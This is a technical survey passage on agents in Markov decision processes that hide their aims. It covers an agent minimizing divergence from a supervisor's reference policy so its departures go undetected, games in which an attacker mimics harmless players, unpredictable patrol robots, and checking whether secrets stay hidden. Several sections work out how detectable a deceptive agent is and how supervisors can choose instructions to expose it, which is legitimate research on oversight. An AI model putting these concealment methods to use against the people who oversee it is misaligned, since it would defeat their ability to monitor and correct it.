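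One test used a 4 by 4 grid with the same slippery moves as the larger grids. The supervisor wants the agent to reach a green square, which happens eventually under any policy, and the agent wants to reach one of several red squares with probability 0.3. After a few dozen rounds, the divergence was close to its limit of 0.150.

During the search, the divergence between the two current policies sometimes jumped while the divergence against the best possible agent fell. The jumps came from mistakes in the current agent's policy that a better agent would not make. A supervisor should therefore judge a candidate reference policy by solving the agent's convex program against it, not by the divergence computed during the search.

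Even the final value of 0.150 is low. By the coin-flip bound, it means an obedient robot still reaches a red square at least 10% of the time. On so small a grid, the agent can plausibly blame a visit to a red square on the robot's slips, whatever the instructions.

### Minimizing accidental success

The coin-flip bound also suggests a much simpler method. If the agent must succeed with probability $\nu^A$, the bound on its divergence rises as the reference policy's own chance of reaching the agent's target falls. Karabag and colleagues therefore replace the maximin problem with

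$$\min_{\pi^S}\;\Pr\nolimits^{\pi^S}(\lozenge R^A)\quad\text{subject to the supervisor's own tasks.}$$

This is a linear program in the occupation measures, so a computer can find the global optimum quickly. The program doesn't involve $\nu^A$, so the supervisor needs to know what the agent wants to achieve but not how often it wants to achieve it.

On the 4 by 4 grid, this linear program and the alternating method each gave a reference policy with a divergence of 0.150. This agreement suggests, but does not prove, that 0.150 is the maximum.

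The example with $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ shows how the linear program can fail. Action $b$ leads to $q_1$ or $q_2$ 30% of the time, compared with 40% for action $a$, so the program selects $b$ and gets 1.22 instead of 1.30. It accounts only for whether the agent succeeds, not how. The agent ends in $q_2$ 60% of the time, which an obedient agent rarely does under $a$.

The loss has no upper limit. Suppose action $a$ never led to $q_2$ and went to $q_3$ instead. A reference policy of always taking $a$ would then make the divergence infinite. But $a$ would still reach the agent's target 32% of the time, so the linear program would still choose $b$.

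The linear program finds the best reference policy if the agent can always meet the coin-flip bound, as in the four-state MDP. Its success on the small grid may mean that the agent can come close to the bound there.

### An opponent who reacts

A supervisor cannot always write the instructions. A web server, for example, doesn't tell its clients how to behave, but it can choose how to respond to them. *Identity Concealment Games* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2021) studies games in which a hostile player tries to reach a set of winning states while resembling an *average player*, whose fixed policy describes how harmless players behave. In the server example, the hostile player is an attacker trying to overload the server, and the average player is a genuine client who might overload it by accident.

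At each step, both players choose actions simultaneously, and each sees the state and all of the other's past actions. Both know the average player's policy $\pi^{Av}$. If the hostile player uses $\pi^1$ and the opponent uses $\pi^2$, the quantity at stake is

$$KL\big(\Gamma^{\pi^1,\pi^2}\,\|\,\Gamma^{\pi^{Av},\pi^2}\big).$$

The hostile player minimizes the divergence while winning with probability 1, and the opponent maximizes it. The opponent doesn't know whom it faces, so it uses the same policy against everyone, and that policy appears on both sides of the divergence. The opponent cannot change how average players act, but it can steer the game into situations where hostile players act differently from them. If no policy wins with certainty, the hostile player can instead minimize the divergence plus a penalty for the chance of losing.

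The opponent sees actions, so a single action that an average player would never take reveals the hostile player. Karabag and colleagues also identify *trap states*, from which the opponent can keep an average player from ever winning. A hostile player who enters one must either risk losing or win in a way that proves it is not average. Fixing the average player's policy leaves an ordinary MDP for the opponent, which can be solved for the policy that minimizes the average player's chance of winning from each state. The traps are the states where this minimum is 0. The hostile player needs a way to win that avoids the traps against every possible opponent.

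The same calculation gives a lower bound on how visible the hostile player must be. By the coin-flip bound, if the opponent can limit an average player's chance of winning to $b$, a hostile player who wins with certainty has a divergence of at least $\ln(1/b)$. For example, if a server can limit the chance that genuine clients overload it to 1%, any attacker who is certain to succeed has a divergence of at least 4.6 nats. If average players always win eventually, the attacker can behave like one.

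Karabag and colleagues prove that every identity concealment game has an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. *Value iteration* computes an equilibrium by repeatedly updating each state's value from the values of the states that could come next.

If the opponent doesn't play its equilibrium policy, the hostile player may be able to hide better, but it first has to learn what the opponent does. Experimenting would expose it, so Karabag and colleagues give an algorithm that learns only from recorded games between the opponent and average players. Given enough recordings, the algorithm produces a policy whose chance of losing is below a chosen limit and whose divergence is within a chosen margin of the best possible. This guarantee holds with a probability as close to 1 as the hostile player chooses, and they give a finite upper bound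 on the number of recordings needed. An opponent with a fixed but imperfect policy can therefore reveal its weaknesses in ordinary games against harmless players.

### What narrow instructions cost

Giving the courier more flexible instructions makes her departures harder for the company to detect. If the company tells her always to head for the bridge, her errand on the hill gives it an average of 0.144 nats of evidence of a departure each morning. If it tells her to choose the hill one morning in six, perhaps to spread the traffic, the average falls to 0.032 nats. If it tells her to choose the hill one morning in three, she can do her errand on half of her mornings by obeying.

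These differences add up to 3 nats after about 21 mornings under the strict instruction and 93 under the looser one. At that total, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality guarantees her almost no protection from detection.

Many real instructions forbid some actions and let the agent choose among the rest. In an appendix to the 2021 version, Karabag and colleagues treat such an instruction as a set of permitted policies and let the agent minimize its divergence from the closest one. Permitting more actions can lower that minimum but never raise it. If the company allows both roads, the courier can take the hill road as often as she likes with a divergence of 0. The optimization problem remains convex when there is an upper limit on how long the agent may take, so discretion doesn't make deception harder to compute.

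Strict instructions also have drawbacks that the maximin problem leaves out. It requires the supervisor's tasks to succeed often enough but doesn't count the time they take. On the 4 by 4 grid, the reference policy moved gradually away from the red squares as the search went on, and the objective didn't penalize detours. A supervisor could limit the expected number of steps, and the simpler method would still be a linear program. Even with that limit, an honest courier would have to queue at a congested bridge when the hill road would be quicker.

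An instruction that makes one rival task easy to detect may let an agent pursue another without disobeying. "Always head for the bridge" exposes a courier with an errand on the hill, but a courier with an errand at the bridge can follow it and still get where she wants to go on three mornings out of four.

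## A patrolling robot that is as unpredictable as possible

A security robot on an authorized patrol has no reference policy to resemble and only has to keep an intruder from predicting its route. Savas and colleagues look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;H\big(\Gamma^{\pi}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\lozenge R)\ge\nu,$$

where $R$ is the set of states in which the robot has completed its temporal logic task.

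Suppose the robot starts at a junction where a left turn leads to the gate and a right turn leads to a second junction. There it can turn towards the loading bay or the car park. If it chooses evenly at both junctions, the three routes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. Savas and colleagues use a small MDP with three paths like these to show that uneven choices can give higher entropy. If the robot turns right at the first junction with probability 2/3 and still chooses evenly at the second, all three routes are equally likely and the entropy rises to 1.585 bits, the maximum for three routes.

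### Entropy state by state

The entropy of a path is the uncertainty about the first move, plus the uncertainty that remains about the second move once the observer has seen the first, and so on. Under a stationary policy, the uncertainty about the next move depends only on the current state. Savas and colleagues call it the *local entropy*:

$$L(s)=-\sum_q p^{\pi}(s,q)\log_2 p^{\pi}(s,q).$$

The move at time $t$ therefore adds $\sum_s\Pr(s_t=s)\,L(s)$ on average. Summing over all times turns the probabilities into expected visits $x_s$, which gives

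$$H\big(\Gamma^{\pi}\big)=\sum_s x_s\,L(s).$$

For the two junctions, this total is 1 × 0.918 + 2/3 × 1 = 1.585 bits. The robot can raise it by making the probabilities of its moves at a state more even, or by returning more often to states where its moves are uncertain.

### When no policy is best

Returning more often can raise the entropy without limit. Suppose the robot sits at a charging point, leaves with probability $p$ at each step and then drives to the gate, where it stays. It spends $1/p$ steps at the charging point on average. Each of them contributes $h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, so the total entropy is

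$$H=\frac{h(p)}{p}.$$

This is 2 bits for $p=1/2$, 4.7 bits for $p=1/10$ and 8.1 bits for $p=1/100$, and it keeps growing as $p$ falls. At $p=0$ the robot never leaves and the entropy drops to 0, so no stationary policy maximizes it. There is only one route, so all of the uncertainty is about when the robot leaves.

Savas and colleagues prove that every MDP falls into one of three cases. The case depends on the sets of states in which the robot can stay forever and still get from any state in the set to any other.

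- The maximum entropy is *infinite* if the robot can stay in such a set forever and still have more than one possible next state somewhere in it. Two rooms between which it chooses afresh at every step are enough.
- It is *unbounded* if staying in any of these sets always fixes the next state, but the robot can leave at least one of them. Every stationary policy then has finite entropy, and some other policy always has more. The charging point is an example.
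- It is *finite* if staying always fixes the next state and the robot can never leave. The three-route patrol is an example, as the robot stops wherever it arrives.

The restriction to stationary policies matters in the unbounded case because a robot that varied its behaviour over time could draw its departure time from a distribution over the whole numbers that has infinite entropy.

A robot on an open floor can usually return to a square it has left, so most patrols have infinite or unbounded maximum entropy. Savas and colleagues therefore limit the expected number of steps before the robot finishes to $\Gamma$. Once $\Gamma$ is large, doubling it adds only about one bit of entropy at the charging point.

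### The convex program and its link to KL divergence

The computation has four steps. One first attaches the automaton that records the robot's progress on the task, then finds the sets in which the robot can stay forever and checks which of the three cases applies. In the finite and unbounded cases, one treats the sets that the robot can never leave as end points and solves

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\;-\sum_{s,q}y_{s,q}\log_2\frac{y_{s,q}}{x_s}$$

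over the remaining states. Here $y_{s,q}$ is again the expected number of moves from $s$ to $q$, and the constraints are the same as in the courier's problem. In the unbounded case there is also the time limit $\sum_s x_s\le\Gamma$. The last step recovers the policy from the solution, as before. The program is again convex, and a solver needs time polynomial in the size of the MDP. (The same maximum also gives the most that an adversary can learn from a deterministic program modelled as an MDP.)

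This is the program for deceiving a supervisor with every reference probability $p^{\pi^S}(s,q)$ replaced by 1. The connection is clearest when there is a finite number $N$ of possible paths. If $U$ gives each of them probability $1/N$, then

$$KL\big(\Gamma^{\pi}\,\|\,U\big)=\log_2 N-H\big(\Gamma^{\pi}\big).$$

Maximizing entropy is therefore the same as minimizing the KL divergence from a uniform reference distribution over paths. At the robot's first junction, two of the three routes go right, so the robot goes right with probability 2/3.

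If the robot can wait or go round in circles, there are infinitely many paths, so no distribution can be uniform over them. The entropy can then grow without bound because the robot has no fixed reference to approach. Under a uniform reference, even an absurd detour is as plausible as the direct route. This suits a patrol, but a courier who spent her spare time on such detours would attract her company's attention.

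### Patrols on a grid

In the first experiment by Savas and colleagues, a robot must cross a grid to a target square while avoiding squares that would trap it. Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. The robot must reach the target with probability 1, which takes at least 14 steps on average. With $\Gamma=14$, it can use only the shortest paths. With $\Gamma=60$, it spreads its visits over much more of the grid and still always arrives. Solving the program took about two to three minutes on a desktop computer.

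The second experiment measures predictability by the number of yes-or-no questions an observer needs to identify the robot's next square. The observer knows the transition probabilities and asks about one square at a time, starting with the most likely. Asking about groups of squares would sometimes take fewer questions. The robot never slips on this grid. Savas and colleagues give it five tasks: the first is to reach the target safely, and each later task adds a square to visit on the way. Every task has a time limit of 33 steps, the minimum expected time for the fifth. Both the entropy and the number of questions fall as the tasks become more restrictive, with a large drop at the fourth task. The last two tasks force the robot along an S-shaped path, which leaves little or no time for detours.

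A third experiment uses a random MDP with 200 states, in which the robot can reach its target with probability 0.75 at most. If a success probability of 0.5 is enough, the observer needs about twice as many questions against the new method as against an older algorithm by Paruchuri and colleagues. A second algorithm from the same older work, which maximizes the randomness of the robot's actions, does no better than the new method. Savas and colleagues explain that this second algorithm does not use the randomness in the environment.

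Whether that randomness should count toward the robot's unpredictability depends on what the observer can see. The courier's path entropy is highest when she heads for the bridge with probability 2/3. The table compares two observers' uncertainty about which road she takes. One can check whether the bridge is open before she sets out, and the other cannot.

| Probability of heading for the bridge | Path entropy | Entropy left once the observer has checked the bridge |
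|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.811 bits | 0 bits |
| 2/3 | 1 bit | 0.689 bits |
| 1/2 | 0.954 bits | 0.75 bits |

If the courier always heads for the bridge, her path entropy is high, but the informed observer can predict her road every time. Against this observer, an even choice is better than the policy with maximum path entropy. A robot that slips on a wet floor faces the same problem if an intruder can tell where the floor is wet.

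### Patrols that never end

Many patrols have no final square. If the robot keeps choosing at random forever, its total entropy is infinite, so every such policy gets the same score. If its total entropy is finite, the robot must eventually settle into a routine that an observer can predict perfectly.

Chen, Li and Yin (2022), in *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, therefore maximize the *entropy rate*, the average entropy per step in the long run:

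$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n H(s_0,\dots,s_n)=\sum_s \mu_s\,L(s),$$

where $\mu_s$ is the long-run share of time that the robot spends in state $s$. These shares take the place of the expected visits in the convex program, and they must add up to 1. The task must succeed with probability 1.

Their main structural result is that if the robot can get from any state of the MDP to any other under some policy, a stationary policy with the maximum entropy rate keeps it returning to every state forever. If a policy instead kept the robot in one part of the building, letting it leave through one door with a small probability $\varepsilon$ would add entropy of the order of $\varepsilon\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. This would also change how the robot divides its time, but that change can lower the entropy rate only by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. For small enough $\varepsilon$ the gain is larger,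 so a policy that keeps the robot out of any state cannot be optimal.

A building with one-way doors doesn't satisfy this condition. Chen and colleagues divide it into parts within which the robot can move back and forth, and start with the parts the robot can never leave. They compute the best rate the task allows in each part. They then work backwards through the building, comparing the value of staying in a part with the value of moving on. If the task rules out some states within a part, the structural result applies to the remaining states.

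In the first case study, a robot maximizes its entropy rate while moving between five regions, and must keep visiting certain squares to communicate with its base. It ends up in two connected regions, which together give it more freedom than the third region it could choose. An observer needs 2.56 questions per step on average to follow it. If the robot instead maximizes total entropy with Savas and colleagues' method, the observer eventually needs none. The robot that maximizes the entropy rate does not always choose evenly among its moves, because near a wall some moves leave it with fewer options afterwards.

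In the second case study, a deadline limits how unpredictable the robot can be. The robot collects data at one station and must deliver it to another in the same region within a fixed time. With limits of 8, 5 and 3 steps in the three regions, the highest achievable rates are 0.68, 0.86 and 0.81 bits per step, so the robot settles in the second region. If the limit there were 1 step, the rate would be 0, and with no limit it would be 1.18.

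The entropy rate is a long-run average, so behavior that lasts only a finite time doesn't affect it. Chen and colleagues therefore let the robot take a deterministic route to its final region. They suggest maximizing total entropy for that part of the journey if its predictability matters.

### An observer who learns the robot's habits

The observers discussed so far know the robot's policy and lack only the results of its random choices. In *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2018) consider an observer who does not know the policy and tries to estimate the robot's transition probabilities by watching it. The robot must use a stationary policy, because otherwise there would be no fixed probabilities to estimate.

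*Fisher information* measures how much one observation reveals about an unknown parameter. If the robot turns right with probability $p$, the Fisher information in one turn is

$$I(p)=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

It is lowest at $p=1/2$, where it equals 4, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The *Cramér–Rao bound* converts it into a limit on accuracy. Any unbiased estimate $\hat p$, meaning one that is correct on average, based on $n$ independent turns satisfies

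$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)\ge\frac{1}{n\,I(p)}=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

After 100 turns, the standard error is at least 0.05 for a robot that turns right half the time and 0.03 for one that does so 90% of the time.

For a state with several possible successors, Karabag and colleagues define the *transition information* as $\iota_s=1/\sum_q p^{\pi}(s,q)\,(1-p^{\pi}(s,q))$. The robot minimizes $\sum_s x_s\,\iota_s$ over the states where the observer can see its moves, subject to completing its task. This problem is again a convex program. The objective penalizes both revealing moves and frequent visits, whereas maximizing entropy rewards the robot for returning to places where it moves at random.

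At the two junctions, these objectives pull in opposite directions. If the robot turns right at the first junction with probability $p$ and chooses evenly at the second, the total information is

$$\frac{1}{2p(1-p)}+2p.$$

The best $p$ is a little below 0.4. Karabag and colleagues report 0.38 for an example with the same two decisions, which gives a total of 2.88. Maximum entropy requires $p=2/3$, which gives a total of 3.58. To hide its habits, the robot should go to the second junction less often than it would under maximum entropy, because an observer could learn about another of its choices there.

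Karabag and colleagues also compare the policies on an 11 by 11 grid without slips. When the robot that maximizes entropy is limited to 15 steps on average, it behaves much like the least inferable one. With limits of 60 and 120 steps, it wanders and gives the observer many more observations. The observer can then estimate the transition probabilities more accurately, even though each route is still hard to predict.

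The sum $\sum_s x_s\,\iota_s$ is only a stand-in for the observer's error. If the robot is certain to visit each of $m$ observed states, the total mean squared error of unbiased estimates is at least $m^2$ divided by this sum. If the robot may miss some of the states, the bound also shrinks with the square of the smallest visit probability among them.

### A random route to an obvious place

Random moves can still produce predictable behaviour on a larger scale. In another experiment by Karabag and colleagues, a robot crosses four regions of 20 by 20 squares, connected by bridges. The policy that is hardest to infer randomizes individual steps, but the robot always leaves a region by the same bridge. An adversary interested in the bridges could wait there. When Karabag and colleagues add a penalty for revealing the choice of bridge, the robot varies its exits, but the expected number of observed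 moves rises from 82 to 98.

Path entropy has the same weakness. It is the sum of the entropy of the destination and the entropy of the route given the destination, so it can be large even when the destination is certain. On the grids of Savas and colleagues, the robots had to reach one target square with probability 1, so an intruder always knew where they would finish, however random their routes were.

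A robot whose route has maximum entropy can still pass through a point that is easy to guess. Suppose a robot crosses a 5 by 5 grid from one corner to the opposite one by a shortest path. There are 70 such paths, and using all of them equally often gives the maximum entropy of 6.13 bits. An intruder then has a 1.4% chance of guessing the whole route. But 36 of the 70 paths pass through the centre, so an intruder who waits there meets the robot 51% of the time. The robot could instead cross the middle diagonal at each of its five squares with equal probability. This would lower the path entropy to 4.96 bits, but it would also reduce the intruder's best chance of meeting the robot on the diagonal to 20%.

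If an intruder cares where the robot is at a given moment, its position at that moment should be hard to predict. *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies this version of the problem, using the entropy of the distribution over states as it changes over time. This entropy is always finite, even when the path entropy is infinite. But the robot may need a policy with memory, because stationary policies cannot always achieve a required level of entropy.

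## Checking whether an observer can ever be certain of a secret

Entropy averages over everything an observer might see, so a policy with high entropy can still occasionally produce a record that reveals the secret. Opacity rules out such records by requiring every run that contains the secret to look the same to the observer as some run that does not, however likely each run is.

The idea of opacity comes from the analysis of security protocols, the fixed exchanges of messages that programs use to log in, pay or vote. Much of that analysis checks whether an eavesdropper can learn a secret value, such as a key. This check doesn't suit a ballot, because the eavesdropper already knows the possible values, "yes" and "no", and the secret is which one the voter sent. Shi, Bu and Fu (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes*, credit Laurent Mazaré with introducing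 opacity in 2004. Mazaré (2004), in *Decidability of Opacity with Non-Atomic Keys*, defines it by comparing a protocol's possible traces, using a similarity relation between messages. He proves that an algorithm can decide whether the property holds, even when keys are built from other messages.

The notion of opacity then spread to general models of systems. *Modelling Opacity Using Petri Nets* (Bryans, Koutny and Ryan, 2005) applied it to Petri nets, in which tokens move between places. *Opacity generalised to transition systems* (Bryans, Koutny, Mazaré and colleagues, 2008) extended it to any system that moves between states by labelled steps, and included a simple voting system as an example. Saboori and Hadjicostis brought it to the automata of discrete-event systems, where engineers had long studied the opposite problem of deducing hidden faults from visible events. *On the history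 of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (2018) describes opacity as a strong form of the failure to diagnose, since diagnosis fails if even one fault can go unnoticed, while opacity requires this of every secret.

### Two logs and a phone call

Suppose the courier's company keeps one log of when she passes the depot gate and another of when she scans a parcel. Before she leaves, a clinic may phone her, and neither log records the call. If there is no call, she goes to the customer, scans the parcel on delivery and finishes her round. If there is a call, she goes to the clinic and stays there, scanning the parcel now and then to look busy. The secret is that she is at the clinic.

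This automaton has five states: *depot*, *summoned* (still at the depot, but after the call), *road*, *clinic* and *customer*. It has five transitions:

- depot to summoned, by the unobservable event *call*
- depot to road, by *gate*
- summoned to clinic, by *gate*
- road to customer, by *scan*
- clinic to clinic, by *scan*

The observer knows the automaton and sees only gates and scans. The *state estimate* after a record is the set of all states the courier could be in at that point. The system is *current-state opaque* if no possible record gives an estimate containing only secret states.

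The *subset construction* finds every estimate that can arise:

1. Start with the initial state and add every state that unobservable events can reach from it.
2. For each observable event, collect the states that this event can reach from the current set, and again add whatever unobservable events can reach from those.
3. Treat every new set in the same way, and stop when no new sets appear.

The first set is {depot, summoned}. A gate event takes depot to road and summoned to clinic, so the next set is {road, clinic}. A scan turns this into {customer, clinic}. A second scan cannot occur at the customer's address, so observing one leaves only {clinic}, and further scans do not change the set.

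These four sets and the moves between them form the *observer automaton*. The record "gate, scan, scan" leads to {clinic}, so it reveals the secret. After only one scan the observer may strongly suspect the secret, but a system fails to be opaque only if the observer can become certain. Shi and colleagues point out that a system can be opaque while the observer is 99% sure.

### Changing one transition

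Suppose the courier leaves the clinic for the road after a scan, so the last transition leads from clinic to road. The table compares this with another change, in which she stays at the clinic as before but can also scan several parcels at the customer's address.

| Record | Original | Clinic scan leads to road | Repeated scans at customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | depot, summoned | depot, summoned | depot, summoned |
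| gate | road, clinic | road, clinic | road, clinic |
| gate, scan | customer, clinic | customer, road | customer, clinic |
| gate, scan, scan | clinic | customer | customer, clinic |
| gate, scan, scan, scan | clinic | impossible | customer, clinic |

With the first change, the observer can never narrow the courier's current location to the clinic alone, so the system is current-state opaque. But the observer can still learn the secret after she leaves the clinic. A courier who went straight to the customer could not have scanned twice, so after the second scan the observer knows that she is now with the customer and was at the clinic just after passing the gate.

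The second change also removes this problem, because someone with the customer can then produce any number of scans, just as someone at the clinic can. No later record lets an observer tell them apart.

### Which moment the secret concerns

The main variants of opacity differ in what the observer must never know for certain:

- *Current-state opacity*: that the system is in a secret state now.
- *Initial-state opacity*: that it started in a secret state.
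- *K-step opacity*: that it was in a secret state at a particular moment, from that moment until $K$ observed events later.
- *Infinite-step opacity*: the same, with no limit on the delay.
- *Language-based opacity*: that the sequence of events belongs to a secret set.

The language-based version suits secrets about order, such as "she went to the clinic before the customer". Write $P$ for the operation that deletes the unobservable events from a sequence, $L_S$ for the secret sequences and $L_{N}$ for the non-secret ones. The requirement is then

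$$P(L_S)\subseteq P(L_{N}),$$

so every record that a secret sequence can produce must also be one that a non-secret sequence can produce.

Current-state opacity is K-step opacity with $K=0$, and a larger $K$ makes the requirement stricter. With the first change, the courier's automaton is one-step opaque but not two-step opaque. Balun and Masopust (2021) note in *Comparing the Notions of Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems* that Yin and Lafortune showed that an automaton with $n$ states is infinite-step opaque exactly when it is $(2^n-2)$-step opaque. A five-state automaton that cannot leak a secret within 30 observed events can therefore never leak it.

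In an initial-state version of the example, the clinic phones before the logs begin. The courier starts either at depot or at summoned, and the secret is that she started at summoned. Two scans reveal this in the original automaton and after the first change, but no observation reveals it after the second change.

Even K-step opacity can hide only the time of a secret visit, not the fact that it happened. Suppose two runs fit the record. In one, the courier was at the clinic just after the gate, and in the other she was there only after the first scan. The observer knows that she went to the clinic but cannot tell at which of the two moments. Balun and Masopust (2022), in *Verifying Weak and Strong k-Step Opacity in Discrete-Event Systems*, credit Falcone and Marchand with noticing this gap. Their remedy, *strong* K-step opacity, requires a run with the same record that avoids the secret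 states throughout the last $K$ observed steps. The ordinary version is then called *weak*.

### Turning one check into another

A program that checks current-state opacity can also check the other variants if one first modifies the automaton. For initial-state opacity, *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) explains that one can label each state with the run's starting state, which turns the secret about the past into a secret about the current label.

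Balun and Masopust's 2021 paper completes a set of such conversions that Wu and Lafortune began. The conversion for infinite-step opacity adds two copies of the automaton and a visible event, the marker, which can occur once at any time. The marker moves the system from a secret state into copy 1 or from a non-secret state into copy 2, and the new secret is that the system is in copy 1. If the observer ever becomes certain that the system is in copy 1, the state when the marker occurred must have been secret.

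When the marker is placed just after the gate in the courier's automaton, with the first change applied, the estimate becomes {clinic in copy 1, road in copy 2}. One scan changes it to {road in copy 1, customer in copy 2}, and a second leaves only {customer in copy 1}. The current-state check therefore finds the delayed leak.

The opposite conversion adds one state that is neither secret nor non-secret. Every non-secret state can move to it unobserved, and from there the system can produce any event. If the observations up to some moment are consistent with a non-secret state, a run through that state can also produce any later observations, so an observer who was not certain of the secret at that moment cannot become certain of it afterwards.

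### Why the check is expensive

The courier's observer automaton needed four of the 31 non-empty sets of states, but others need far more. One example is an automaton with states 0 to 20 and two visible events, $a$ and $b$. In state 0, $b$ leaves the system where it is, while $a$ either leaves it there or moves it to state 1. From each of the states 1 to 19, either event moves the system to the next state. Once at least 20 events have been recorded, state $i$ (for $i$ from 1 to 20) belongs to the estimate exactly when the $i$-th most recent event was an $a$. The observer automaton must therefore distinguish every pattern of the last 20 events, which takes $2^{20}$ sets, or about a million, for a system with 21 states.

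Yin attributes the computational difficulty to the form of the question. Opacity requires that *for every* secret run there *exists* a non-secret run with the same record. Finding one pair of matching runs would be easy, since searching through pairs of states is enough. But showing that a secret run has no match requires following all the alternatives at once, which is why the estimates are needed.

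Checking any of the five variants is *PSPACE-complete*, even with only two observable events. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and most computer scientists expect that none of them has a polynomial-time algorithm. Checking opacity is in PSPACE because a program can guess a revealing record one event at a time and remember only the current estimate, which takes one bit per state.

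The hardness comes from an older problem, deciding whether an automaton is *universal*, meaning that every input sequence leads to at least one accepting state. *On Opacity Verification for Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) connects the two problems by treating accepting states as non-secret and all other states as secret. If some sequence leads only to non-accepting states, an observer who sees it is certain that the current state is secret, so the automaton is universal exactly when it is current-state opaque.

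*Speed Me up if You Can* (Balun and Osička, 2023) shows that an algorithm much faster than the subset construction is unlikely to exist. The proof turns a logical formula with $n$ variables into an automaton with $2n+2$ states that is current-state opaque exactly when some true/false assignment satisfies the formula. One very long record takes the estimate through all $2^n$ assignments, and if none of them satisfies the formula, only secret states remain at the end. A much faster opacity check would therefore solve such formulas faster than the *strong exponential time hypothesis* allows. This widely used conjecture holds that, for formulas with long enough clauses, no algorithm is much faster than trying every assignment.

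The conjecture rules out running times below roughly $2^{n/2}$ for an automaton with $n$ states, while the known algorithms take roughly $2^n$. For 40 states, ignoring polynomial factors, the fastest possible algorithm could take anywhere from about a million steps to about a trillion.

Checking is easier for systems with a single observable event, where a record is only a count. Initial-state opacity then takes polynomial time to check, and the other variants are coNP-complete, which is still hard but easier than PSPACE-complete on the usual conjectures. Combining systems makes checking harder, since ten interacting modules with five states each have nearly ten million joint states, and an estimate is a set of those states. Yin reports that checking modular systems can be EXPSPACE-hard, so even the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the description.

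### Looking backwards for delayed leaks

For the delayed variants, Yin and Lafortune's *two-way observer* avoids copying the automaton by splitting a record at the moment of interest. A forward estimate contains the states the system could have reached after producing the first part of the record. A backward estimate, computed by reading the rest of the record in reverse, contains the states from which the system could have produced the rest. The state at the split must lie in both estimates.

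In the courier's automaton after the first change, splitting "gate, scan, scan" just after the gate gives a forward estimate of {road, clinic}. Two scans are possible only from the clinic, so the backward estimate is {clinic}. The intersection is therefore {clinic}, and the observer knows the secret.

Each estimate can be any of $2^n$ sets, so there can be up to $4^n$ combinations. The method in Balun and Masopust's 2022 paper reduces this to about $n2^n$. It pairs one secret state with the set of non-secret states that share its estimate, then follows a single run from the secret state alongside every matching run from the others. If the second part of a pair becomes empty within $K$ observed events, no non-secret alternative is left and K-step opacity fails. For the courier after the first change, the pairs are

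$$(\text{clinic},\{\text{road}\})\xrightarrow{\text{scan}}(\text{road},\{\text{customer}\})\xrightarrow{\text{scan}}(\text{customer},\varnothing),$$

so the secret comes out after two steps. With repeated scans at the customer's address, the second part is never empty.

For 20 states, the worst case falls from about a trillion combinations to 21 million pairs. The search reaches pairs in order of distance and processes each one once, so a larger $K$ does not increase the worst-case running time. Older methods remain faster in the worst case when $K$ is very small, up to about eight for 20 states and two observable events. Balun and Masopust also convert strong $K$-step opacity into weak $K$-step opacity in polynomial time, so the same search can check both.

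### Where no algorithm can exist

All these methods require the number of estimates to be finite. In a Petri net whose token count can grow without limit, the subset construction may never finish. A finite system can also have a secret that no finite automaton can recognize, such as "she has visited the clinic exactly as often as the customer", because the count has no upper limit. Balun and Masopust (2021) restrict language-based opacity to secrets that finite automata can recognize, because comparing sets of sequences is otherwise undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

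Continuous time causes the same difficulty. For *timed automata*, which are finite automata with clocks, opacity is undecidable in general. With one clock, it is decidable if the observer sees every action but undecidable if some actions are unobservable. It is also decidable if time advances in whole steps.

Changing only the observer can make the problem undecidable, even for a finite system. Yin describes *Orwellian* observation, in which later events change how the observer reads earlier ones, as when a declassification order opens old files. No algorithm can check opacity against every observer of this kind, although restricted versions are decidable.

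### When one hidden run is enough

A planner with only one secret task may not need every secret run to look like a non-secret run to the observer. In *Existential Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems with State Observations*, Huang, Tong and colleagues (2026) define a system as *existentially opaque* if at least one secret run produces the same observations as some non-secret run. Their observer receives a signal from each state instead of seeing events.

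In their example, an agent starts in region 1 of a four-region workspace, and visiting region 2 is the secret. Regions 1 and 3 give the same signal, and regions 2 and 4 give another. If the agent moves through regions 1, 2 and 4, no other path produces the same signals, so the system is not opaque. But if the agent waits one step in region 1 before entering region 2, the observer receives the same three signals as from the path through 1, 3 and 4. The courier's original automaton is existentially opaque for a similar reason, since she can hide at the clinic as long as she scans no more than once.

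Huang and colleagues present existential opacity as a necessary and sufficient condition for a planner to find a run that keeps the secret. This is correct if the run must include the secret. If the planner may leave the secret out, any non-secret run is enough, even if the system lacks this property.

The weaker requirement also takes much less computation to check in a finite system, because it only has to hold for some secret run rather than every one. For a secret about the current state, searching through pairs of states is enough to check it, and 20 states give at most 400 pairs. However, the agent must be able to choose its run, and the observer must not know which one it chose. An observer who knew that the courier always went to the clinic and scanned once would know the secret without reading the logs.

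## Changing a system's behaviour or its output to protect a secret

If the check finds a record that reveals the secret, a designer can stop the system from producing that record or change what the observer receives. Both methods have drawbacks, and some versions fail once the observer knows about them.

### A taxi that asks for directions

A *location-based service*, such as a map or a restaurant finder, needs its users' locations. Wu (2014), in *Verification and Enforcement of Opacity Security Properties in Discrete Event Systems*, treats the service's server as the observer. The server has a model of how users tend to move around the area, but it gets information about a user's current position only from queries. A common protection is *cloaking*, in which a trusted intermediary replaces the exact position with a region that contains several other users. Cloaking hides the position in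 a single query, but when a user keeps sending queries, the server can compare the regions with the possible routes and rule places out. Wu uses an opacity check to show that the server can still infer the exact position.

Suppose a self-driving taxi reports its zone to a map server whenever it needs directions. The zones are the harbour (H), the market (M), the old town (O) and the park (P). From its depot, the taxi makes three trips:

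- to a hotel, with the reports H, M, O, P
- to a clinic, with the reports M, O, P
- to a therapist, with the single report O

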